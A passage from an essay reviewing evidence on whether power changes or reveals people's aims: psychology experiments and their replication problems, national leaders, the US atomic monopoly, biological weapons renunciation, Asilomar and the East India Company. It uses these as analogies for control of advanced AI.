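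A leader's followers are affected the same way whether her aims have changed or she has only gained better opportunities to act on them. The difference matters for predicting what someone would do with far more power. Careful tests with large temptations could reveal a person's aims in advance if those aims stay the same, but no test done beforehand would be enough if power itself changes them.

### How well the findings hold up

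Asking people to write about a time they had power is cheap and easy, so it became the usual way to study power. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 399 experiments in which 54% of the methods for creating a sense of power relied on memory, imagination or role play. But because the instructions mention power, participants can guess what the researchers expect and behave that way, which psychologists call a demand effect.

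Khademi and colleagues tested this with 1,632 people online. Some did the writing task, while others got real control over how many lottery tickets five other people received. Many more people guessed the study's purpose if they had done the writing task. People with power described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks, as earlier research would predict. But power had no significant effect on the risks they took when their choices affected their own payment.

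Other researchers have had trouble making people feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting data so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. In the first two, standard methods changed neither how powerful people felt nor how much they cared about their reputation. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (2019) found that the writing task didn't produce the expected positive emotions among paid online workers, who widely dislike it.

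Defenders of the writing task can point to *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017), which found in four experiments that the task's effects shrink or even reverse if people struggle to think of a time when they had power. This could explain some failed replications, since an online worker may have had less power to remember than a business student. But it could also be used to excuse almost any failure, unless researchers measure beforehand how easily people can remember such a time.

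The second reply is statistical. *Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?* applied a p-curve analysis to published experiments on power. If the significant results came only from luck and selective reporting, few of their p-values would be far below the significance threshold. The analysis indicated that the experiments contained real evidence. But it can't distinguish an effect of power from an effect of participants guessing what the researchers want, because both are real effects on behaviour.

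*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis of 813 samples with 269,534 participants, is the largest test of the theory proposed by Keltner and his co-authors. It found that the theory is well supported and that power increases approach more than it reduces inhibition. The sample size makes it hard to dismiss the whole field, but pooling studies doesn't remove a bias that many of them share.

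The meta-analysis also found that power affects behaviour mostly through emotion, which fits poorly with the idea that power clarifies people's aims by making them think harder. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Tyler Sabey, who led the work, says "power is like caffeine" because it strengthens what would normally be there. He found that powerful people are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive, take risks and commit sexual harassment. The caffeine comparison is his interpretation of broad patterns, since the meta-analysis didn't follow the same people's aims before and after they gained power.

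*The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) combined 245 samples and found that people's sense of power explained their behaviour better than their actual power did. Actual power made people bolder if it made them feel powerful, but its direct effect was to make them more inhibited. So a ruler with an enormous technological lead who still felt threatened might not behave like the confident students in these experiments.

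### Chief executives and rulers

Leaders of companies and countries have far more power than students in experiments, but they aren't given it at random. People who want power for bad reasons may be more likely to get it, so a leader's corruption doesn't prove that power caused it.

Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) studied large American companies in the 1990s. They counted chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only executives on its board, or also held the titles of chair and president. Stock returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives. This could happen even if those chief executives had the same aims as their colleagues, because a group's decisions average out individual mistakes. If five executives make independent errors of the same typical size, the average of their judgments has a typical error 45% as large (1/√5). A chief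 executive who ignores the other four therefore typically makes errors more than twice as large as the group's.

Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Economic growth often changed after an autocrat died, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, but they found no clear effect in democracies. So leaders matter more when there are fewer limits on what they can do. This fits the idea that power reveals differences between people, although those differences may be in competence rather than aims.

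Most autocrats start out with limits on their power, because their own insiders can overthrow them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups. But some rulers gradually take control of appointments and the security services until nobody in their party or army can remove them.

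Weeks (2012) compared how often different kinds of government started military conflicts. Civilian dictators who answered to a strong party were no more likely to start them than democracies were, while dictators without such a check were more likely to. She gives two reasons, neither of which depends on power having changed the dictator's aims. Dictators without a check have less to fear if they lose, and the kind of man who fights his way to personal rule tends to believe in force already.

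A better test would follow the same ruler as he escapes other people's control. Geddes, Wright and Frantz took a step towards this in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018) by rating dictatorships each year on how far the ruler personally controls the party and the security forces. These ratings measure his power, but finding out whether his aims changed would require honest diaries, letters or records of private meetings from before and after he escaped control, which few dictators leave.

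### "Hubris syndrome"

Owen and Davidson (2009) make the boldest claim that power changes real leaders. David Owen is a former British foreign secretary who trained as a doctor, and Jonathan Davidson is a psychiatrist. They reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and proposed that leaders can acquire a disorder in office, which they call hubris syndrome. Its 14 symptoms include contempt for advice, excessive confidence, and a belief that only history or God can judge the leader. A diagnosis requires at least three symptoms, including at least one of the five they consider unique to the syndrome. They think the syndrome is most likely to develop after years of great success with few constraints, and that it usually fades once the leader loses power. Their cases include Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

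If they are right, their diagnoses support the hypothesis that power changes aims, but their method is weak. They worked from public records and biographies, without examining anyone. They also knew how each leader's career had turned out, and a risky decision that would have looked courageous had it succeeded can look like hubris once it has failed. Half of the symptoms also appear in the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, which normally begins long before a leader takes office, so those symptoms may predate power. Owen had also been a political opponent of Thatcher, so an independent diagnosis would be desirable. Psychiatrists' standard manuals don't recognise the syndrome.

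Garrard and colleagues, including Owen, looked for more objective evidence in 2014 by analysing how three prime ministers spoke in Parliament. Blair's use of some words, such as "I", "me" and "sure", changed over time. But throughout their time in office, Thatcher and Blair favoured "we" over "I" more strongly than John Major, who had no such diagnosis. That difference was there from the beginning, so it can't be the result of years in power, and may have come from their personalities or their parties.

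### From a few dollars to a decisive technology

Leaders in the second study by Bendahan and colleagues earned $59 on average and made 15 decisions. They had done nothing to get their power and couldn't lose it. The head of an AI company has usually spent years getting to the top, has to watch for rivals, and would be deciding on matters that affect millions of people.

These differences could bias the results in either direction. The experiments may exaggerate how selfish people become, because taking a few dollars from an anonymous student does little harm, and a ruler might be more careful with people's lives. But they may also understate the effect of power, because an hour is too short for people to get used to flattery, make enemies or forget what life was like without power. The experiments also use ordinary students, while the people who seek great power are a select group.

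The experiments also offer people only a short list of options, and a larger sample would not fix that. Someone who controlled a superintelligence would have to decide which options to consider, and could pursue aims that nobody has ever had the means to achieve. A good experiment on aims would ask people in detail what they wanted, give real power to some of them at random, ask again, then take the power away and ask a third time. If their wishes changed and then went back, the power had probably changed only what they could get away with. If the change lasted, it would be reasonable to say that the power had changed them.

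The evidence slightly favours the hypothesis that power reveals aims people already have over the other three. This hypothesis fits the experiments on moral identity and helping, and the finding that individual leaders have more effect where there are fewer limits on them. But several of those experiments rely on the discredited, or at least doubtful, writing task, and the studies of leaders can't separate aims from competence. The best experiments, by Bendahan and colleagues, show that more power leads to more selfish behaviour, but this could be because people's aims changed or because they had better opportunities to pursue the aims they already had. The claim that power makes people's ultimate aims clearer has almost no direct support, because the experiments on goals tested something else. The claim that aims stay vague has even less, because the only recorded attempt to repeat the two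 experiments that supported it failed.

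## When holders of a decisive technology held back

Between August 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, which gave it far more power than any experiment gives its participants. It dropped two on Japan in the first days of that period and never used one in war again, even to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. This is the best-documented case of a state holding back with a weapon nobody else could match. But the country had very few bombs for most of those four years, which weakens the case as evidence of self-restraint.

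### Fifty bombs and thirty bombers

The table gives two counts of the stockpile, one from the US Department of Energy, which makes the country's warheads, and one from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a reference work. Gartner's numbers are higher, and more than double the department's for 1947 and 1948. The department has the records, so its count is probably more accurate.

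| Year | Warheads (Department of Energy) | Warheads (Gartner) | Total explosive power in megatons (Department of Energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

The bombs were also awkward to use. David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) describes weapons so large that crews had to hoist them into the aircraft from a pit. They were stored unassembled, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days. Until the end of 1948, only about 30 B-29 bombers could carry them, all based in New Mexico. The B-29 could not fly from there to Moscow and back, so an attack would have needed bases abroad.

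Only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew how small the U.S. nuclear stockpile was. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law on atomic energy, complained in 1949 that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

### The case for striking first

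Before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, some people wanted the United States to attack it or threaten to. In *Nuclear Monopoly*, the political scientist George Quester examined their arguments and asked why the US government never acted on them. Blackwell notes in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of the book, that the advocates included Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann, the air force general Curtis LeMay and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project.

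The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the most carefully argued case for preventive war. He was prepared to carry out the threat of a one-sided nuclear war to prevent a later war in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. Nobody in 1948 could have known the actual numbers, but suppose that a war that year would have killed 5 million people, and that waiting carried a 5% chance of a later war that would kill 200 million. Waiting would lead to 10 million deaths on average, twice as many as attacking. But Quester doubted that a preventive war would have solved the problem for good. If it only halved the later risk, attacking would also lead to 10 million deaths on average (5 million at once and 5 million later), and Russell's argument would fail.

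Gentile, a military historian, finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread among American officers and influenced post-war planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking the first blow. The boldest public call came in August 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, when Navy Secretary Francis Matthews proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned his speech, and a few days later President Harry Truman said on the radio that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

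### The offer to give up the bomb

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and some of the scientists wanted international control of the bomb, as the Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* recounts. In January 1946, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons.

The American proposal began as the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who led its board of consultants. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The consultants thought inspections would not be enough, because the same uranium and plants can supply power stations or bombs, and inspectors would always lag behind governments that had a reason to cheat. They proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself.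 A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize the plants on its territory. Other countries would notice and have perhaps a year to respond before the first bomb was ready.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the commission on June 14, 1946, after adding punishments for violators and insisting that no country should be able to veto them. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and setting up controls afterwards. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and no plan could work without the Soviet Union. In May 1948 the commission reported that there was no point in continuing.

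The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs and then trust a closed country. At the end, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists might not. Baruch's demand about the veto made refusal easier, but Joseph Stalin would probably have refused the original version too. In August 1945 he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to let foreigners run mines in his country.

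The offer was real, but how much the United States would have given up depends on how long its monopoly would otherwise have lasted. Groves expected up to twenty years, while the government's leading scientific advisers expected only three or four. The scientists turned out to be right, and anyone who believed them at the time would have been giving up an advantage that was soon to disappear anyway.

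### Whether the bomb made American aims clearer

Truman expected the American monopoly on the atomic bomb to bring a great geopolitical advantage, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* (American Foreign Relations). But in public he spoke mainly of keeping the bomb safe because, he said, it was "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world".

In May 1948, almost three years after Hiroshima, the Army Secretary asked for a policy on when to use atomic weapons. The National Security Council responded that September with *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, known as NSC-30. It concluded that the armed forces should be ready to use them, that the president would decide, and that nobody should settle in advance whether, when or how to use them. Attacks should advance "the fundamental and lasting aims of U.S. policy", but NSC-30 does not describe those aims.

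NSC-30 at least settled who would decide whether to use atomic weapons, which had not been obvious. The President and the Bomb's *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”* reports that a State Department official had just suggested that the president, the National Security Council and the military chiefs should decide together.

Two months later, another Council paper set out the aims of reducing the Soviet Union's power and changing how it behaved abroad. The fullest statement of aims came in April 1950, in the Council's *NSC 68* (1950). Truman had ordered a review of the country's "objectives in peace and war" when he approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and this paper was the result. *NSC 68* defined the nation's fundamental purpose as protecting a free society built on the dignity of the individual. It called for a large military build-up and rejected preventive war, partly on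 the grounds that a surprise attack would be morally corrosive.

The United States stated its aims most clearly after its nuclear monopoly had ended. The Soviet bomb seems to have done more to make officials define what they wanted than four years of monopoly had. This counts against the hypothesis that power makes aims clearer. It fits better with the hypothesis that aims stay vague and the holder mainly protects its position.

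The record also allows a more flattering reading. Officials kept NSC-30 vague on purpose because they feared that any public debate about whether to use the bomb would encourage the Soviet Union to attack. The government also had definite aims by then, such as rebuilding Western Europe through the Marshall Plan, but these came from the conflict with Stalin. It is hard to find an aim that American leaders adopted because they had the bomb.

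### Why Truman never ordered a strike

A shortage of bombs and the size of the Soviet army explain much of why the United States held back. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a committee study an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. Their plan called for 133 bombs, but the stockpile in 1948 was 50. The committee concluded in the *Harmon Report* (1949) that even a successful attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and would make most of its people more willing to fight. Soviet troops could meanwhile have occupied Western Europe, and officials still doubted in *NSC 68* (1950) that the bombing would prevent this.

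Tannenwald (2005) adds in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that people did not yet regard the atomic bomb as decisive. A firebombing raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima.

Something besides weakness must have held American leaders back, because they still didn't start a preventive war after the stockpile had grown. The historian Marc Trachtenberg (1988–89) argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* that they did become bolder as it grew, which is what we would expect if weakness was the main reason. He finds that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly common from 1945 to 1954, and that the government became more willing to take risks once its build-up had shifted the balance in its favour. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wondered privately whether the country might have a duty to start a war at the best moment. But by the end of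 1954 his government had formally rejected preventive war, although it could have done far more damage than Truman could in 1948.

Quester answers that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon, likewise gives moral aversion to starting war as probably the most important reason for holding back. The report's author, whose name is blacked out, worked at the University of Maryland, where Quester taught, so the two opinions may not be independent.

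Quester's argument requires only that the American public was unwilling to start a war. People can hold that attitude and still approve of using a terrible weapon in a war that somebody else started. In a survey shortly after the Second World War, about 86% of Americans approved of the bombing of Japan. Allen (1948) described similar support for using the bomb in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, warning that in a new war the public might force a reluctant president to use it, because they would not accept American deaths that the bomb could prevent.

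Tannenwald's account also shows why a general taboo can't explain restraint in the early years. The belief that any first use of nuclear weapons is wrong began to emerge only in the 1950s, through protest movements, pressure from countries without the bomb, and habit. The American government resisted it. In 1945, restraint came mainly from Truman's own reaction. On August 10, the day after Nagasaki, he stopped further atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that killing another 100,000 people was too horrible to contemplate. He later put the bombs under a civilian commission, refusing to give the armed forces custody.

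The last explanation is that bombing would have served no political purpose. Destroying Soviet cities would not have given the United States a friendly Russia, and someone would have had to occupy the country and keep it from building a bomb in secret.

Lack of means is probably enough to explain why nobody attacked before 1949. For the next five years, when the Soviet Union had few bombs and the United States had hundreds and then more than a thousand, moral aversion and the lack of a worthwhile aim are better explanations. Historians can't test these explanations by rerunning those years without Truman or with ten times as many bombs. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, describes this kind of work as writing the history that never happened, and warns policymakers against expecting clear lessons from it.

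### Whether the bomb won concessions

A state can also benefit from a weapon by threatening to use it. The United States gained little this way during its nuclear monopoly. At a conference in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, teased his American counterpart by asking whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded nothing. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, although it had no atomic bomb of its own.

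In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested whether this was typical. They examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. They counted a threat as successful if the target met every demand without the challenger having to use force.

| Comparison | Success rate of nuclear-armed challengers | Success rate of the others |
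|---|---|---|
| All threats | 20% | 32% |
| Challenger has the bomb and target doesn't, against all other threats | 16% | 33% |
| All threats, adjusted for military strength, stakes and other factors | 29% | 41% |
| Threats against non-nuclear targets, adjusted in the same way | 24% | 40% |

There is no sign that the bomb makes threats more effective, though the lower rates don't prove that it makes them less effective, since the adjusted difference for all threats could easily be chance. Nuclear-armed states weren't noticeably bolder either. 78% of them backed up their threats with a show of force, compared with 74% of the others. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that states usually want to obtain something, such as territory or hostages, and a nuclear weapon can only destroy it. A nuclear threat is also hard to believe when the issue matters much less to the challenger than the outrage that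 using the weapon would cause.

These rates could mislead if nuclear weapons win concessions before anyone makes a threat. Suppose a nuclear state has 100 disputes and its opponents give way quietly in 60 of them. It makes threats in the other 40, and 8 succeed (20%). A state without nuclear weapons also has 100 disputes. Its opponents give way quietly in 25, and 24 of its 75 threats succeed (32%). The nuclear state has the lower success rate, but it wins 68 disputes and the other state wins 49. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for this distortion with a model that estimates both whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat works, and they got the same answer, although quiet concessions leave little evidence for any model to use.

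Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, object that most of these threats had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They count only ten real nuclear threats since 1945 that demanded a change, and judge three successful. They argue that a large nuclear advantage should help most when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan in 1945, because the target could not take it into account before entering the conflict. In disputes where both sides know about the weapons, the opponents who don't back down early are the most determined.

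On the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig defends his opposite finding, that the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win crises. But some of the victories in his data come from crises in which nobody made a threat. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) also disputes four historical cases that believers in nuclear superiority rely on, including the Cuban missile crisis.

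Sechser and Fuhrmann's evidence is more convincing for ordinary disputes, but their explanation depends on the bomb destroying what a state might want to seize and causing outrage when used. A technology that avoided either problem might be much better at coercion.

### The scientists who built it

Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat had learned that the Germans had given up their attempt, which removed that original reason for joining, and he left Los Alamos. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. Nearly everyone else stayed, and Rotblat later wrote that they did so because they were curious whether the bomb would work, hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers.

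In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by a committee in Chicago chaired by James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. It also suggested that atomic bombs might go unused like poison gas, which armies had held back because public opinion would have disapproved. A panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war and that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions.

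Leo Szilard, who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction and had helped to start the American project, then organised a petition. About 70 Chicago scientists signed the July 17 version, which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, but Groves held it until August 1, and Truman almost certainly did not see it before Hiroshima.

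Even if Szilard's petition had reached Truman, he could have found scientists who disagreed with it. In a poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory in July 1945, 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, 26% preferred a demonstration in America, and 15% favoured whatever use would end the war fastest. Szilard did not always oppose force either, since Quester counts him among the advocates of preventive war.

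The scientists had the most influence while nobody could build the bomb without them. Once the plants worked and the first bombs existed, the government needed their advice less, and an engineer who objected was easy to replace. They won an important victory in 1946, when they successfully lobbied Congress for civilian control of atomic energy, but they did not shape the decision to use the weapon. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman went ahead three months later, and in 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

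### Giving up germ weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and three months later he renounced toxins too. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Unlike Truman, Nixon gave up weapons his country already had, without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) describes a government review that found little military use for them, since they act slowly and depend on the weather. The country could already deter attacks with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also much cheaper to make than atomic bombs, so a strong country had good reason to discourage weaker ones from developing biological weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson had pressed this argument on Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger.

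The promise was hard to check, even from inside the government. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's order. The breach was small, and the American renunciation has otherwise held for more than half a century.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own programme. The convention bans developing, making and storing such weapons but provides no inspections. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth about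 the outbreak only in 1992.

Former Soviet scientists have said that their superiors thought the American renunciation was a trick. If so, the lack of inspections was harmful both because the United States couldn't prove it had stopped and because the Soviet Union could hide that it hadn't. In 2001 the American government rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch violators and feared they would expose commercial secrets.

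### Asilomar

Biologists agreed to a different kind of restraint when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some of these experiments, such as putting antibiotic-resistance genes or tumour-virus genes into bacteria. The pause lasted about seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it.

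In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. The rules required special laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them for the riskier experiments, and prohibited a few entirely. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

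The limits delayed the researchers somewhat, and a few lost ground to competitors. But they had a strong reason to accept the limits, because Congress might have imposed harsher ones, and they didn't have to give up the technology. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American research in the field, turned the recommendations into rules for everyone it funded. It could check compliance through local committees and withhold money from offenders, though it didn't catch every violation. In 1977 a journalist revealed that a group in San Francisco had used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had approved it. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, as experiments failed to produce the feared dangers, and had dropped most of them by the early 1980s.

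The American rules did not bind private companies that took no public money, although most followed them voluntarily. Berg wrote in 2008 that agreement had been possible partly because nearly all the scientists involved worked for public institutions and could speak freely. He warned that it will be too late for such an agreement once company scientists dominate a field.

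## How states brought powerful companies under control

Berg's warning was about fields that companies dominate. The fullest record of a state trying to control a powerful company concerns the English East India Company, a trading firm that conquered much of India with its own army. The company's letters and accounts survive from before and after it gained that power, so historians can compare its aims in the two periods.

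### A trading firm conquers Bengal

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on December 31, 1600. The charter gave the Company a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Later charters extended the monopoly and let the Company raise troops and make war in Asia. For its first century and a half, the Company mostly bought spices, cotton and silk, paid for much of it in silver, and kept its trading posts with the permission of the Mughal emperors and their governors.

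In 1756 the nawab, or governor, of Bengal captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured it, and on June 23, 1757, he fought the nawab at Plassey with about 3,100 men against roughly 50,000. Clive won and lost fewer than 30 men, mainly because he had plotted with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, and with Bengal's leading bankers. Most of the nawab's army stood aside, and Mir Jafar became the new nawab under the Company's protection. The Company's soldiers were well trained, but they could not have beaten a state that size if the people it depended on had stayed loyal.

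The Company replaced nawabs who disappointed it, and in October 1764, at Buxar, it defeated an alliance that included the Mughal emperor. In August 1765 the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Clive expected these to bring in 25 million rupees a year. Paying 6 million for administration and defence, 4.2 million to the nawab and 2.6 million to the emperor would leave 12.2 million, or about £1.65 million. The British government's revenue was then roughly £10 million.

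The Company's army is widely said to have had 260,000 men in 1803, about twice as many as the British Army. Counts of only its regular regiments give about 155,000 for 1805, and the British Army grew to about 250,000 during the war with Napoleon. By either count, a private firm had an army comparable in size to that of the state that had chartered it. But it never threatened London, because it was months away by sea, most of its men were Indians with no reason to fight in England, and Britain had the navy.

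### From trade to taxes

In the 1610s Thomas Roe, the English ambassador to the Mughal court, advised the East India Company to seek its profit "at sea, and in quiet trade", and called land wars in India a mistake. But in 1687, during a war with the Mughals, the Company's directors told their officials in Madras to build up enough power and revenue to found "a large, well-grounded, sure English dominion in India for all time to come". The Mughals won that war and made the Company pay a fine, and the directors went back to trading.

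The wish to rule territory appears in the Company's letters seventy years before Plassey. This supports the hypothesis that power reveals aims its holder already had. But the people who wrote the letter of 1687 were long dead by 1765, and the directors of 1757 mainly wanted their trade in Bengal back.

A company's aims can also change because different people gain influence, even if no one changes their mind. Clive took £234,000 from Mir Jafar after Plassey, and a parliamentary committee later counted more than £2 million in presents to the East India Company's employees and others between 1757 and 1766. Young men who would once have gone to Bengal to trade now went to get rich from politics. Some came home, bought Company shares and seats in Parliament, and voted to continue the policies that had made them rich.

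After 1765, the East India Company used Bengal's taxes to buy the cloth it shipped to London, which it had previously bought with silver. A weaver could pay his tax and then receive the same money back for his work, so exports became a way of sending tax revenue to Britain.

The directors in London resisted parts of this. They told their officials not to expand beyond the three provinces, since wars were expensive. They also ordered employees to sign agreements not to accept large presents. In early 1765, after the order had reached Calcutta, the council there still took about £140,000 from a new nawab. A letter took around six months to reach Bengal, so a governor could start a war, win it and make his fortune before anyone in London could object.

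Shareholders also pushed the directors to raise the dividend from 6% to 12.5% within about a year of learning of the Bengal revenue, which the directors thought reckless. But nobody in charge proposed giving the revenue back. The directors objected much less to the Company ruling Bengal than to the cost of conquest and to employees keeping the proceeds.

### The Bengal famine

The harvest in Bengal partly failed in 1768, and drought returned in the autumn of 1769. By May 1770 people were starving on a huge scale. The Company's council had discussed leniency for peasants who could not pay in February, but then raised the land tax by 10% to meet its revenue targets, on the advice of Mohammed Reza Khan, who ran much of the administration for the Company. It bought 120,000 maunds of rice (roughly 4,500 tonnes) for its army. Some of its employees and their Indian agents cornered local grain supplies.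 Relief kitchens in Calcutta and Burdwan fed about 3,000 people a day, in a region of some 30 million.

Officials at the time thought a third of the population, about ten million people, had died. The historian Rajat Datta puts the number nearer 1.2 million. The demographer Tim Dyson finds ten million barely credible, because nobody had population figures for most of Bengal and many of the missing had moved elsewhere.

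Historians also disagree about how much of this was the Company's fault. Its defenders point to the drought, a smallpox epidemic and earlier food crises under other rulers. They also say it had few trained administrators and may not have been able to cut taxes by much. Critics reply that it kept collecting taxes. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the new governor, reported that net revenue in 1771 had exceeded that of 1768 because collectors had "violently kept up" the old level. This is the most damaging evidence, since it comes from the Company itself and doesn't depend on the death toll. Taking more tax from fewer people must have worsened hunger and made recovery harder.

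The arrangement of 1765 also contributed. The Company controlled Bengal's revenue while the nawab's government remained formally responsible for order and justice, so neither had both the means to feed people and a clear duty to do it.

### Parliament takes over by stages

News of the famine shocked people in Britain, but the Company's debts gave Parliament an opportunity to intervene. The Company had spent most of Clive's surplus on its army and fortifications. Its employees in Bengal had also paid their fortunes into its treasury there in return for bills that it had to honour in London. In the summer of 1772 a banking crisis made credit scarce, the Bank of England lent the Company less than it asked for, and the directors turned to the government for help.

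The government had a financial interest in rescuing the Company. Since 1767 it had taken £400,000 a year from the Company in return for letting it keep the Bengal revenue, and many members of Parliament owned shares.

| Act | What Parliament changed | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | A loan of about £1.4 million with a cap on dividends; a governor-general and council named by Parliament; a royal court in Calcutta; ministers could read letters from India | Appointments, trade and most decisions |
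| 1784 | A Board of Control, which included ministers, could read and rewrite orders on war, taxes and government | Appointments and trade |
| 1813 | Other British merchants could trade with India; the Act affirmed the Crown's sovereignty | Its monopoly of tea and of trade with China; administration under the Board |
| 1833 | The Company had to stop trading altogether | Administration, and a fixed dividend of £630,000 a year from Indian taxes |
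| 1858 | The Crown took over the territory and the army | A legal shell, which Parliament dissolved in 1874 |

The Act of 1773 worked badly. Hastings became governor-general with one vote in a council of five, and for about two years three members sent from Britain outvoted him on nearly everything. Ministers could see what the directors were doing but could not change the directors' orders.

In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed giving the East India Company's powers to seven commissioners chosen by Parliament. His opponents objected that whoever controlled the Company's many well-paid jobs could use them to buy a lasting majority. King George III got the House of Lords to reject the bill and then dismissed the government. The Act of 1784 solved the problem by giving ministers the final say on policy while leaving appointments to the directors. People who now fear that a president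 could gain too much power by taking over an AI company have the same worry as Fox's opponents.

That Act also declared schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation", but the conquests continued. Ministers now had the power to stop a war but often did not want to. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered far more than Clive had, while the directors complained about the expense and finally got him recalled.

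In 1857 soldiers of the Company's Bengal Army began a rebellion that spread across northern India. About 6,000 British people died, and by one rough estimate at least 800,000 Indians did, many of them in the famines and epidemics that followed. When Parliament moved to abolish the Company's rule, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, a Company employee, drafted its petition in reply, pointing out that ministers had long had the final say and so shared the blame. That is a good reason to date effective state control to 1784, 27 years after Plassey, although the Company's rule lasted until 1858.

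Indians had no vote on any of these Acts. Their taxes continued to pay the Company's shareholders after 1833, and the Crown ruled them from 1858 to 1947. A state controls a company for its own purposes, which may not include the aims of the people the company has harmed.

### Leopold II and publicity

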